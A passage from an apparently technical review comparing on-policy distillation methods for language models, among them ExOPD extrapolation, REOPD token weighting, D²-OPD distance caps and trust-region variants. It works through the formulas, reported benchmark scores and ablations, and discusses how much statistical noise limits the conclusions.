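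With students that almost never made the planted error, raising λ to 1.40 usually changed nothing within 42 steps. The exception was one of the three runs with the smallest Qwen3.5 student, in which the error rate reached 71%. With other students, the higher λ made a large difference:

| Student | Error rate before | Rise at λ = 1 (points) | Rise at λ = 1.40 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, rarely ending early | 1.3% | 19.8 | 48.1 |
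| Qwen3, ending early more often | 3.8% | 16.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, rarely ending early | 2.0% | 17.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3, often running past the end | 0% | 9.0 | 94.6 |

In the first three rows, the students ended up making the error about twice as often as their teachers. The rise was larger for the Qwen3 student that made fewer errors at the start. The formula implies this, because a lower probability under the reference model means a larger log-ratio.

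Something similar happened with an unplanted error at ExOPD's usual λ of 1.25. Because of a mismatch in the software's prompt formatting, a teacher left out the opening bracket of its list in 22% of samples, and its student did so in 4.6%. Late in training at λ = 1, the student's rate was between 6% and 18% in all ten runs. At λ = 1.25 it exceeded 70% in three of ten runs, and at λ = 2 it exceeded 99% in all three.

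Extrapolation also amplified the lengthening of answers, but that was not simply an error. Li, Jiang and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter mathematics teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student for 30 steps, then tested the student on AIME 2024 and 2025 with two limits on response length:

| λ | Accuracy, limit of about 16,000 tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy, limit of about 32,000 tokens | Responses cut off |
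|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 39.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 36.7% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 34.6% | 62.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 71.1% | 45.4% | 3.9% |

For the same students, a higher λ seems to hurt with the shorter limit and help with the longer one, at least up to 1.5. This weakens some of the evidence against high λ, because Yang and colleagues used the shorter limit when they saw accuracy fall at 1.5. A short limit does not explain every decline, since Fang and colleagues saw a large drop at λ = 2 with a limit of nearly 32,000 tokens.

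### Can extrapolation correct the teacher?

It is tempting to think so. Post-training made the teacher better than the reference model, so going further in the same direction might remove more of the teacher's remaining errors. For errors that post-training made less common, this is right. But the formula treats every change the same way. For a choice between an error and a correct token, the target satisfies

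$$\operatorname{logit}q_\lambda=\lambda\operatorname{logit}q-(\lambda-1)\operatorname{logit}p_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

where $q$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the error rates of the teacher and the reference model. Consider four errors that the teacher makes equally often:

| Reference model's error rate | Teacher's error rate | Target at λ = 1.25 | Target at λ = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
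| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.07% | 20% | 52% | 72% |

Extrapolation makes the first error slightly less common, leaves the second unchanged, and makes the other two more common. The error that was almost absent before post-training increases the most in frequency. This can happen without log-ratio hacking, because even a student that matched the extrapolated target perfectly would make the error more often than its teacher.

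Whether extrapolation helps overall therefore depends on how well the log-ratio tracks correctness. RL with an outcome reward should make it do so to some extent, and the gains in same-size distillation suggest that it does. The direct measurements are less encouraging, though most of them compare a teacher with a student of a different size. They are still relevant to ExOPD because, when the reference model is the student's starting checkpoint, the log-ratio at the start of training equals the plain OPD score.

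In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) examined the scores teachers gave to final-answer tokens in responses from Qwen3-1.7B. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave positive scores to the answer in 40.8% of incorrect responses and negative scores in 20.4% of correct ones. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to nearly all answers, right or wrong. These figures may understate how useful a teacher is, because it may already have penalised the reasoning that led to a wrong answer, as in the ice-cube example.

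Measurements over whole responses give similar results, though. *DiffGate* (2026) reports almost identical levels of teacher–student disagreement on correct and incorrect mathematics responses. On programming tasks, disagreement was somewhat higher for incorrect responses, at 0.551 nats per token compared with 0.478 for correct ones. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compares correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt, and on some tasks the teacher favoured the incorrect one more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size lowered that share by only a few percentage points.

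Ding and Zhang trained a student only on responses whose answer tokens had scores of the wrong sign, and it still did about as well as with ordinary OPD. They got a comparable result without a teacher by giving a fixed negative score to the 20% of tokens the student found least likely. This suggests that some of OPD's benefit comes from suppressing unlikely tokens rather than from the teacher's knowledge. If so, extrapolation has less useful knowledge to amplify than OPD's gains suggest, but the experiment covered only one small student and one teacher.

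Errors are hardest to notice when the teacher and student agree on them. If both give a wrong step the same probability, its OPD score is zero. ExOPD's extra term is also zero if the reference model gives the step that same probability. If post-training made the wrong step more likely, the extra term is positive and training reinforces the step. For example, if a wrong answer has a probability of 60% under the reference model and 90% under the teacher, the ExOPD target at λ = 1.25 gives it 93%.

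Agreement of this kind can begin partway through a response. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, found long stretches of low KL in more than 60% of the student responses they examined. The KL can be low because both models are right, or because the student has made an error or started repeating itself and the teacher's probabilities fit the faulty text. Ending training responses at such stretches made the responses 60% shorter and raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%, so the discarded text had contributed little.

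Detecting a shared error therefore requires information from outside the models' probabilities. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) checks the student's responses with an outcome reward and drops those where the teacher's preference conflicts with that reward. *DuoOPD* (2026) also checks whether the teacher can solve the problem itself. If the teacher succeeds where the student failed, DuoOPD gives it the correct solution when it scores the student's attempt, which makes it less likely to follow the student's error. Neither check helps correct a response when both models fail, because the teacher has no correct solution.

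## Limiting the extra push token by token

Checks against an outcome reward only work on problems with known answers. REOPD, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids this limit by using the three probabilities that ExOPD already computes for each token: the student's, the teacher's and the reference model's. It keeps the part of the update that matches the student to the teacher and varies only how much of the log-ratio it adds.

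### Separating matching from extrapolation

In ExOPD's token cost, $a_t-(\lambda-1)r_t$, the first term matches the student to the teacher and the second pushes the student past it, with the same λ − 1 for every token. REOPD replaces that constant:

$$c_t=a_t-\gamma\,q_t\,r_t$$

The effective coefficient $1+\gamma q_t$ replaces λ. The weight $q_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and differs from token to token, while all tokens in a micro-batch (the part of a training batch that the software processes at once) share the budget γ. Setting γ to 0 gives plain OPD, and setting every $q_t$ to 1 with a constant γ gives ExOPD.

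The two terms are split because a large disagreement between student and teacher calls for different treatment in each. The student may have the most to learn from the teacher at tokens where they disagree strongly, so weakening the matching term there could discard a useful signal. But those tokens are a poor place to push past the teacher, because the student does not yet match the teacher there.

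### The weight on each token

Let $x=\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$ for the token that the student sampled. REOPD estimates the discrepancy between the two models as

$$\delta=e^x-x-1,$$

which is zero when they give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Averaged over the student's choices, δ equals the reverse KL, because $-x$ averages to the reverse KL and $e^x$ averages to 1. The simpler estimate $-x$ has the same average but is negative for tokens that the teacher prefers, so it would not work as a measure of distance for a single token.

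The weight is $q=e^{-\delta/\tau}$. Sun and colleagues set τ to 0.007, which makes it very strict:

| Teacher's probability compared with the student's | δ | q |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1 |
| 5% lower | 0.0013 | 0.83 |
| 10% lower | 0.0054 | 0.46 |
| 10% higher | 0.0047 | 0.51 |
| 20% lower | 0.0231 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.1931 | about 0.000000000001 |

The weight depends only on the ratio of the teacher's and student's probabilities for the sampled token. A token with probability 0.002% under the teacher and 0.001% under the student therefore gets the same near-zero weight as one with 80% and 40%. The weight can also be 1 at a position where the two models assign different probabilities to every other token.

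Sun and colleagues report no results for other values of τ, although it determines how far apart the models can be before extrapolation stops.

### The budget for each batch

Two statistics set the budget. One is the share of the total log-ratio that remains after weighting, and the other is the typical size of what remains:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum|r_t|\,q_t}{\sum|r_t|},\qquad s=\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big[(q_t r_t)^2\big]}$$

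The budget's target is $B_0\,\rho/s$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. During the first ten budget updates, the software sets $B_0$ to half the root-mean-square size of the matching term $a_t$, then keeps it fixed. Without the limit, the typical size of the extra term, $\gamma s$, would therefore be about $\rho/2$ times the matching term's initial size.

As an invented example, suppose $B_0$ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5. If $s$ is 0.4, the target is 0.25, which is ExOPD's usual setting. If $s$ is 0.08, the formula gives 1.25 and the cap reduces it to 1. This cap keeps the effective coefficient from exceeding 2. Running averages smooth the two statistics and the budget, so one unusual batch has little effect.

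### What the weight does during training

The student starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first $x$ equals the log-ratio. The weight is then close to zero for tokens with large log-ratios. In the earlier three-token example, the largest weight at the start of training is about 0.0001, so REOPD is effectively plain OPD there at first.

When the student matches the teacher, all three weights are 1, including the one for the rare token whose log-ratio is 4.61. So the weight only delays the effect of extreme log-ratios until the student has caught up with the teacher.

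The weight limits how far past the teacher the student can go. As the student's probability for a token rises above the teacher's, the weight falls and the matching term pulls the student back. With γ at 1, REOPD's average update in the three-token example is zero when the student's probabilities are about 75%, 24% and 1.2%. At the same strength, λ = 2, ExOPD's target would be 46%, 8% and 46%. The REOPD probabilities are about 0.007 nats from the teacher, compared with 0.02 nats for ExOPD's target at λ = 1.25. This calculation covers only one prefix, and it assumes exact averages and a student that can adjust each prefix independently. Unlike D²-OPD, REOPD sets no explicit limit on the KL divergence.

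The average effective coefficient therefore makes the extrapolation look stronger than it is. The average rose from 1.48 over the first ten steps to 1.85 over the last ten in the mathematics run, and from 1.71 to 1.82 in the code run. But many of the tokens in these averages probably have log-ratios near zero, so the coefficient hardly matters for them. When a log-ratio is large, the coefficient falls as soon as the student moves away from the teacher.

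Li, Chen and colleagues show that the variance of ExOPD's token scores includes $(\lambda-1)^2$ times the variance of the log-ratio, and that this part does not shrink as the student approaches the teacher. In REOPD, the weights are all 1 when the student matches the teacher perfectly, so with the budget at 1, this part of the variance is 16 times as large as in ExOPD at λ = 1.25. Sun and colleagues' batches of 1,024 responses average out much of this noise.

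### Results against a tuned λ

Sun and colleagues ran REOPD with the same students, teachers, prompts and number of steps as their ExOPD runs. They compared it with ExOPD at λ = 1.25 and with the best fixed λ from their sweep in each setting:

| Setting | OPD | ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | ExOPD, best λ | REOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one teacher | 46.28 | 47.47 | 47.47 | 47.66 |
| Code, one teacher | 62.55 | 61.72 | 63.60 | 63.45 |
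| Mathematics, two teachers | 46.43 | 46.98 | 46.98 | 47.01 |
| Code, two teachers | 61.99 | 62.90 | 62.90 | 63.32 |

Compared with the best fixed λ, REOPD gave 7 more correct responses in the first setting, 4 fewer in the second, 1 more in the third and 12 more in the fourth. Each mathematics score covers 3,840 responses and each code score covers 2,868, so REOPD and a tuned λ performed about equally well.

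That is still useful if REOPD avoids the tuning. ExOPD has a slight advantage in the comparison, because Sun and colleagues picked the best λ after seeing the test scores. But REOPD has several settings of its own, and these differed slightly between runs. Only the mathematics run held the budget at 0.25 for its first five updates.

All the teachers were also the same size as the student. If a small student could not match a larger teacher's probabilities, many weights would stay near zero, and REOPD might add little to plain OPD.

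### How small a difference the tests can show

A mathematics score averages 32 responses to each of 120 problems. If every response had an even chance of being correct, the standard error of the score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{3840}}\approx0.0081,$$

or 0.8 percentage points. This is the most that random sampling of answers can contribute on a fixed set of problems, since answers to very easy or very hard problems vary less. For the difference between two scores, the maximum is about 1.1 points. REOPD's lead of 0.19 points over ExOPD in single-teacher mathematics is much smaller than that. It is also uneven, with REOPD 1.9 points ahead on the February round of HMMT and 0.9 behind on AIME 2025.

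The choice of problems adds uncertainty that sampling more answers cannot remove. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if their answers never varied, this would be weak evidence that the second model is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Wang recommends comparing models question by question, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Readers cannot do this for REOPD because Sun and colleagues report only the average for each test.

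Small tests make both problems worse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. Averaging 32 responses per problem reduces these swings considerably, but each of the four mathematics tests here still has only 30 problems.

Training also adds variation, and one of Sun and colleagues' ablations gives a rough idea of how much. It sets REOPD's budget to 0, which removes the extra term and leaves plain OPD. This run scored 46.48, while the run labelled OPD scored 46.28. That gap between two runs of the same method is as large as REOPD's lead over ExOPD. Yang and colleagues' ExOPD run, which had almost the same design, scored 48.0, higher than REOPD.

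The mathematics results do not show that REOPD is better than ExOPD. The evidence that REOPD beats plain OPD is somewhat stronger. Its 1.4-point lead could still be partly chance, but ExOPD also beat OPD in both groups' experiments.

### Which part of the method matters

The ablations use the single-teacher mathematics setting:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full REOPD | 47.66 |
| No token weight (q = 1) | 43.39 |
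| No cap on the budget | 47.16 |
| Token weight with a fixed budget of 0.25 | 47.66 |
| Token weight with a fixed budget of 0.50 | 46.81 |
| Token weight with a fixed budget of 0.75 | 46.68 |

Removing the token weight lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average, almost four times the largest standard error that answer sampling could produce. Accuracy fell on all four tests, by 2.4 to 7.2 points, and ended below that of plain OPD. This result comes from a single training run, but it is by far the clearest effect in the experiments.

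The weight seems to matter mainly when the budget is large. With a fixed budget of 0.25, REOPD differs from ExOPD at λ = 1.25 only in using the weight, and it scores 47.66 against ExOPD's 47.47. Sun and colleagues do not report how large the budget became in the run without the weight. If the budget reached the cap, that run was equivalent to ExOPD at λ = 2, well above the 1.25 that worked best in their mathematics sweep.

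The evidence for an adaptive budget is weaker. In full REOPD, the budget averaged 1.00 over the last ten steps of the mathematics run and 0.99 over the last ten steps of the code and two-teacher runs. In those two runs, it already averaged about 0.95 over the first ten steps. With the budget so close to its cap, the token weights provide nearly all the remaining control. A fixed budget of 0.25 gave the same accuracy in mathematics.

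The fixed-budget runs are also hard to reconcile with the full method. Accuracy fell by a point when the fixed budget rose from 0.25 to 0.75, yet full REOPD ended with a budget of 1 and no loss of accuracy. This might be because REOPD used a lower budget early in training, or it might be chance. The cap's apparent benefit is just as uncertain, since removing it lowered the score by only 0.5 points, or 19 correct responses out of 3,840.

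Sun and colleagues do not report response lengths either, so it remains unknown whether the token weight reduces ExOPD's best-documented side effect, which is longer responses.

### When student and teacher agree on an error

A weight based on agreement is useful only if agreement is a reasonable sign that extrapolation will help. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not measure correctness, and that their method cannot detect when both models are wrong about a response.

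Such cases are common where students go wrong. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took 200 partly finished solutions and compared a valid next step with one that violated the question's conditions. In 60 of them, the student's own next step had been wrong. Among those 60, the teacher preferred the invalid step in 49 and the student preferred it in 56.

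In one case, the student was about to state the smallest positive exponent for which that power of 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. The correct answer is 100, but the student favoured 400. The student gave the 4 in 400 a probability of 51.9%, and the teacher gave it 59.7%. REOPD's weight for that token would be 0.22. The matching term would raise the student's probability toward the teacher's, which would bring the weight closer to 1. Whether the extra term then favoured the error would depend on the reference model.

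The weight can still keep a copied error from growing much beyond the teacher's rate. In the earlier example, the reference model makes an error 0.07% of the time and the teacher makes it 20% of the time. ExOPD's target at λ = 1.25 has an error rate of 52%. REOPD's resting point is about 25%, even with a budget of 1, by the same kind of calculation as in the three-token example. The student would still learn the teacher's error, because REOPD leaves the matching term at full strength.

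Luo and colleagues also keep the OPD loss and add a limited extrapolation term, but their term measures how much each token depends on an important condition in the question. The teacher scores the same student text twice, once with the full question and once with that condition hidden, and the term uses the log-ratio of the two probabilities for each token. They clip this log-ratio to between −5 and 5 and give it a weight of 0.2, so it changes no token's probability by more than a factor of about 2.7 before rescaling. The extra loss applies only where the teacher's probabilities are spread over several tokens, whereas REOPD's weight does not depend on the teacher's uncertainty.

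In the example, this raised the correct digit's probability from 31% to 49%, above the wrong digit's 44%. Across the 60 solutions where the student had erred, adding the log-ratio reduced the number of invalid preferences from 49 to 27, while hiding random parts of the question reduced it only to 46. Over six mathematics benchmarks, students trained this way beat plain OPD by an average of 1.6 points with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.0 points with 1.7 billion. The larger student's biggest gain, 5 points, came on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so these averages are about as uncertain as REOPD's.

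## Capping the distance between target and teacher

REOPD extrapolates less past the teacher wherever the student and teacher disagree, while D²-OPD, from Fang and colleagues, directly caps the target's distance from the teacher. Other groups instead limit the target's distance from the student's current probabilities, and some of their methods beat plain OPD without extrapolating past the teacher.

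### One coefficient, many distances

When λ − 1 is small, the KL divergence of the extrapolated target from the teacher at a given position is roughly

$$\frac{(\lambda-1)^2}{2}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the log-ratio under the teacher's probabilities. The variance is close to zero where post-training changed almost nothing, and large where it reversed a preference.

Suppose the teacher gives token A 70% at two positions, each with only two possible tokens. The reference model gives A 68% at the first position and 5% at the second. With λ at 1.25, the target for A is 70.5% at the first position and 86% at the second. The distances from the teacher are 0.00006 and 0.07 nats, so the same λ moves the target more than a thousand times as far at the second position.

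### The constrained target

At each position, D²-OPD considers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Call the result $q_T$, and let $d(v)$ be the direction score of token $v$, which combines the log-ratios against the two reference models. The target is the distribution $q$ that solves

$$\max_q\;(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}[d(v)]-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_T)\le\varepsilon.$$

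The coefficient κ puts a price on distance, and ε is a hard limit. Without the limit, this would be the familiar RL problem with a KL penalty, with $d$ as the reward and the teacher as the reference model. The solution has the same exponential form:

$$q(v)\;\propto\;q_T(v)\,e^{b\,d(v)},\qquad b=\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa+\mu}.$$

Here μ is zero if the target already satisfies the limit, and otherwise just large enough to bring the target back to the limit. If $d$ were the log-ratio against a single reference model, $b$ would be ExOPD's λ − 1, except that $b$ varies between positions.

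To find $b$, the software first tries the largest possible value, $(1-\kappa)/\kappa$. If that target breaks the limit, it bisects the range 24 times, each time testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary. Bisection works because the distance from the teacher never falls as $b$ rises. Its rate of change is $b$ times the variance of $d$ under the target, which cannot be negative. The extra computation made a training step 15% longer than in plain OPD, not counting the time to generate responses.

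Where the limit binds, the size of the log-ratios stops mattering. Doubling every score halves $b$ and leaves the target unchanged.

The usual settings are κ = 0.05 and ε = 1. With them, $b$ can reach 19, which corresponds to λ = 20, so the penalty restrains very little and the hard limit has to do most of the work. For the two positions above, if $d$ is simply the log-ratio, the targets are:

| | First position | Second position |
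|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 68% | 5% |
| Teacher | 70% | 70% |
| ExOPD target, λ = 1.25 | 70.5% | 86% |
| Distance from the teacher (nats) | 0.00006 | 0.07 |
| D²-OPD target, usual settings | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Distance from the teacher (nats) | 0.17 | 0.36 |

D²-OPD makes the two distances far more even, but also makes both larger. The limit is not reached at either position, because moving all the probability to a token with a teacher probability of 70% puts the target only 0.36 nats from the teacher. With ε = 1, the target can put all its probability on any token with a teacher probability of at least 37%.

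The limit does take effect in the earlier three-token example, where the teacher gives 70%, 29% and 1%. It stops the target at the equivalent of λ = 1.89, with probabilities of about 55%, 10% and 35%. ExOPD's target at λ = 1.25 was 73%, 24% and 3%. So even with the limit, D²-OPD's target can be further from the teacher than ExOPD's.

### How much room a rare token has

A limit on the KL divergence also limits how much probability the target can give to tokens that the teacher rarely uses. Suppose a group of tokens has a total probability of ρ under the teacher and $w$ under the target. Looking only at whether a token belongs to the group can never increase the divergence, so

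$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;w\log\frac{w}{\rho}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\rho}\;\ge\;w\log\frac{1}{\rho}-\log 2.$$

The second step uses the fact that the entropy of a two-way choice is at most log 2. Rearranging gives the bound that Fang and colleagues prove:

$$w\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For the two values of ε in their main experiments, it allows:

| Teacher's probability ρ | Largest share at ε = 1 | Largest share at ε = 4 |
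|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 25% | 68% |
| 0.0001% | 12% | 34% |

Capping the distance limits how much probability the target can give to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. A fixed λ sets no such limit, but the cap's limit is high. At ε = 1, tokens with a total probability of 1% under the teacher can get up to 36% of the target's probability. This is the exact maximum, so the limit is not high merely because the formula is loose.

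The limit allows even larger increases in errors that the teacher makes fairly often. In the earlier example, where an error had a rate of 0.07% under the reference model and 20% under the teacher, ExOPD's target at λ = 1.25 had an error rate of 52%. If the student starts with the reference model's rate, D²-OPD's target at the usual settings has an error rate of 86%, the highest the limit allows.

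### Training by forward KL

A target past the teacher may give substantial probability to a token that the student almost never writes. Because the reverse-KL gradient for such a token nearly vanishes, D²-OPD minimises forward KL, still on responses that the student wrote. The gradient of this loss for a token's logit is

$$\pi_\theta(v)-q(v),$$

which approaches $-q(v)$ as the student's probability goes to zero.

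Sampling tokens from the student would estimate this loss badly, because the few samples of a rare token would need very large weights. D²-OPD instead sums over the 16 candidate tokens. It does not rescale the student's probabilities to sum to 1 over those tokens, so the loss also moves probability away from all other tokens.

Some theory supports looking at more than the sampled token. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies how many responses a learner needs to come close to the best student in its model class, as measured by reverse KL. It proves that a learner that sees only the teacher's probability for each token the student chose can need far more responses than one that sees the teacher's full distribution. In the worst case, the factor grows almost in proportion to the number of possible tokens. The student may never pick the tokens that are most likely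 under the teacher. Such worst cases are weak evidence about ordinary training runs, and D²-OPD uses forward KL, but the same reasoning applies to a student that never samples the target's most likely token.

The larger gradient has a drawback. In the planted-error experiments, students trained with forward KL picked up errors that they had never made themselves, while those trained with reverse KL mostly did not. D²-OPD combines forward KL with targets that can make a teacher's error more common. Fang and colleagues measured only mathematics scores, so nobody knows how many such errors its students pick up.

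### Three pairs of models

Fang and colleagues tested D²-OPD on the same three teacher–student pairs as ExOPD. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, from one training run each:

| Teacher and student (parameters) | Teacher | OPD | ExOPD | D²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion to 4 billion | 77.80 | 27.57 | 32.08 | 47.19 |
| 4 billion to 1.7 billion | 34.67 | 14.22 | 20.02 | 22.31 |
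| 30 billion to 8 billion | 78.44 | 38.91 | 33.78 | 46.27 |

D²-OPD has the best average in every row, but its students finish 12 to 32 points below their teachers. They close 37% to 59% of the initial gap.

With 16 responses per problem, sampling alone can give the difference between two of these averages a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The 15-point lead over ExOPD in the first row is far larger than that, but the 2.3-point lead in the second row is not. The second-row lead comes mainly from AMC 2023, since ExOPD did better on AIME 2024. In that row, fine-tuning the student on teacher-written text before plain OPD gave 20.80 and did better than D²-OPD on both AIME tests. In the third row, Direct-OPD scored 44.51, which is also too close to D²-OPD's score to show which method is better.

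D²-OPD's students didn't write very long responses, as ExOPD's did. For the second and third pairs, their responses stayed well below the token limit, while those of several other methods nearly reached it, so part of D²-OPD's lead there may come from finishing more answers before the limit. The cap on distance may help keep responses short, but it isn't necessary for that, because Direct-OPD's students wrote short responses without one.

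### How much the cap contributes

The ablations use the first pair:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full D²-OPD | 47.19 |
| No KL penalty (κ = 0) | 45.59 |
| No hard limit | 43.30 |
| Neither | 42.73 |
| Reverse KL over the same 16 tokens | 44.36 |
| No extrapolation | 34.22 |

Extrapolation accounts for 13 points, and the hard limit for about 4. Even without extrapolation, the student scored almost 7 points more than with plain OPD, so some of D²-OPD's advantage doesn't come from going past the teacher.

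Removing the hard limit lowers the score only slightly, even though it allows much stronger extrapolation. With κ at 0.05 and no limit, $b$ is 19 at every position, which is like running ExOPD at λ = 20. That student scored 43.30, while ExOPD itself scored 32.08 at λ = 1.25 and 23.33 at λ = 2. With neither restraint, $b$ is 10,000, and the target puts almost all its probability on whichever of the 16 tokens has the highest score, however rarely the teacher uses it. That student still scored 42.73, which suggests that overrated rare tokens are not the main danger in extrapolation.

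So the cap does not explain most of the difference between D²-OPD and ExOPD, and neither does forward KL, since the reverse-KL version scored 44.36. The remaining differences are mostly in implementation. At every position, all the versions in the table compare the teacher's top 16 tokens and ignore the rest. They also leave the target at the teacher where the log-ratios hardly vary, which happens when the next token is nearly certain. Any of these could protect a student from bad tokens. A run of ExOPD with the same 16-token comparison would show how much they matter, but Fang and colleagues do not report one.

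The results for the largest teacher are no kinder to a tight limit:

| Limit ε, 30 billion to 8 billion | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.21 |
| 4 | 46.27 |
| 8 | 47.05 |
| 16 | 48.45 |

The loosest limit, ε = 16, gave the best score. It lets the target concentrate entirely on a token that the teacher would write once in nine million times. Fang and colleagues chose ε = 4 for their main result because of how often the limit applied. Early in training, it applied at about 89% of positions with ε = 1 and about 60% with ε = 4, similar to the first pair. This is a reasonable way to choose without looking at test scores, but it means loosening the limit until it applies less often. With the original value of 1, D²-OPD would have scored below Direct-OPD.

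The cap bounds the target's distance from the teacher but does not directly bound the trained student's. The paper reports accuracy, response length and entropy for the trained students, but not their KL divergence from the teacher.

### Limiting the step from the student

In RL, a trust region limits how far an update may move a model from the version that generated the training data. Several groups have applied the idea to distillation, where a common complaint is that a weak student gets extreme scores for tokens to which its teacher assigns almost no probability.

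Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, replace the teacher with a mixture of the teacher and the current student. Their method, TOP-D, gives each sampled token the score

$$\log\Big(\alpha\,\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta}+1-\alpha\Big),$$

with α usually at 0.1 or 0.2. The score can never fall below $\log(1-\alpha)$. Suppose the teacher considers a token a thousand times less likely than the student does. Plain OPD scores it −6.9, and TOP-D with α = 0.2 scores it −0.22. A token that the teacher considers ten times more likely scores 2.3 in plain OPD and 1.0 in TOP-D, so the method shrinks severe penalties much more than it shrinks rewards. Mixing the logarithms of the probabilities would not have this effect, because it would just multiply every score by α.

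The mixture moves toward the teacher as the student improves. If the student matched the mixture exactly at every step, its remaining difference from the teacher would be multiplied by 1 − α each time, and at α = 0.2 about 1% would be left after 20 steps. TOP-D therefore limits how fast the student approaches the teacher, but still trains it to match the teacher eventually.

The method also splits each batch of responses into smaller parts and updates the student on each in turn. By the later updates, the student has already moved away from the model that generated the responses. Clipping limits this drift by no longer pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion in the favoured direction.

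Xie and colleagues report very large gains over plain OPD. Two other groups have since run TOP-D with the same teachers and students, and their results on AIME 2024 look quite different:

| Teacher and student (parameters) | Source | OPD | TOP-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion to 8 billion | Xie and colleagues | 24.58 | 50.42 |
| 30 billion to 8 billion | Fang and colleagues | 30.00 | 29.17 |
| 30 billion to 1.7 billion | Xie and colleagues | 8.96 | 20.31 |
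| 30 billion to 1.7 billion | Zheng and colleagues | 2.29 | 3.85 |

The last row comes from *SAVOR* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both reruns used smaller batches than the original and cut training responses off at 4,096 tokens. Fang and colleagues also used a variant that does not reuse responses. Both groups still found TOP-D ahead of plain OPD, by 4.5 to 10.2 points averaged over all their tests. The benefit seems real, but a doubling of the score does not carry over to other set-ups.

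A constant α has the same flaw as a constant λ, because the distance between the mixture and the student depends on how much student and teacher disagree, which varies between batches and shrinks during training. SAVOR therefore picks a new α for every batch, using the largest value for which the estimated KL divergence between student and mixture averages at most 0.02 nats per token and no more than 5% of tokens score below −0.5. It then trains on the batch several times without computing new teacher scores.

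SAVOR averaged 19.36 on five mathematics benchmarks with three passes over each batch, compared with 15.41 for TOP-D with one pass, but its student processed about three times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that the constant α did better with a single pass, and that the adaptive limit helped only when they reused the responses. That fits the purpose of a trust region, since the student drifts away from the model that generated its data when responses are reused.

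A limit on distance from the student can also apply to sampling alone. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss unchanged but changes how responses are sampled early in training. Each token comes from the distribution closest to the teacher within a set KL divergence from the student. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, and a binary search finds the weight, much as in D²-OPD. The permitted divergence shrinks to zero during a warm-up period. The method scored slightly higher than plain OPD, with 33.2 against 32.3 for one pair of models and 44.4 against 44.0 for another.

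### Sorting tokens by agreement

TrOPD, from Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, has "trust region" in its name but sets no limit on distance. It sorts the student's tokens at random into trusted ones and outliers, and a token counts as trusted with probability

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta},\,1\Big).$$

In this report's first example, the student gave "so" and "but" 50% each, and the teacher gave them 99% and 1%. TrOPD would always trust "so" and would trust "but" 2% of the time. Trusted tokens get their ordinary OPD score. At outliers, the student learns what the teacher would have written through forward KL on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. Early in training, the student also continues responses that the teacher began, and this help is gradually removed by the end.

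With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, TrOPD averaged 51.73 over seven tests of mathematics, science, instruction following and code. Plain OPD averaged 48.29 and the teacher 73.43. A separate ablation on mathematics shows which parts helped:

| Treatment of outliers | Average on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Plain OPD | 46.79 |
| Ignore them | 47.72 |
| Clip their scores | 47.86 |
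| Forward KL | 49.00 |
| Full TrOPD | 49.85 |

Ignoring the outliers altogether was slightly better than learning from their scores, which suggests that those scores were doing some harm.

One result in this paper seems to contradict D²-OPD. When Xing and colleagues used forward KL over the teacher's top 64 tokens at every position, the student collapsed to an average of 1.40. They attribute this to the bias introduced by leaving the other tokens out of the loss. But in D²-OPD, Fang and colleagues kept only 16 tokens and did better than plain OPD, so truncation can't be the whole explanation. D²-OPD rescales the teacher's probabilities over the kept tokens, while TrOPD's formula does not, and TrOPD's learning rate was five times as high. Nobody has tested whether either difference caused the collapse.

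### A short leash on the way past the teacher

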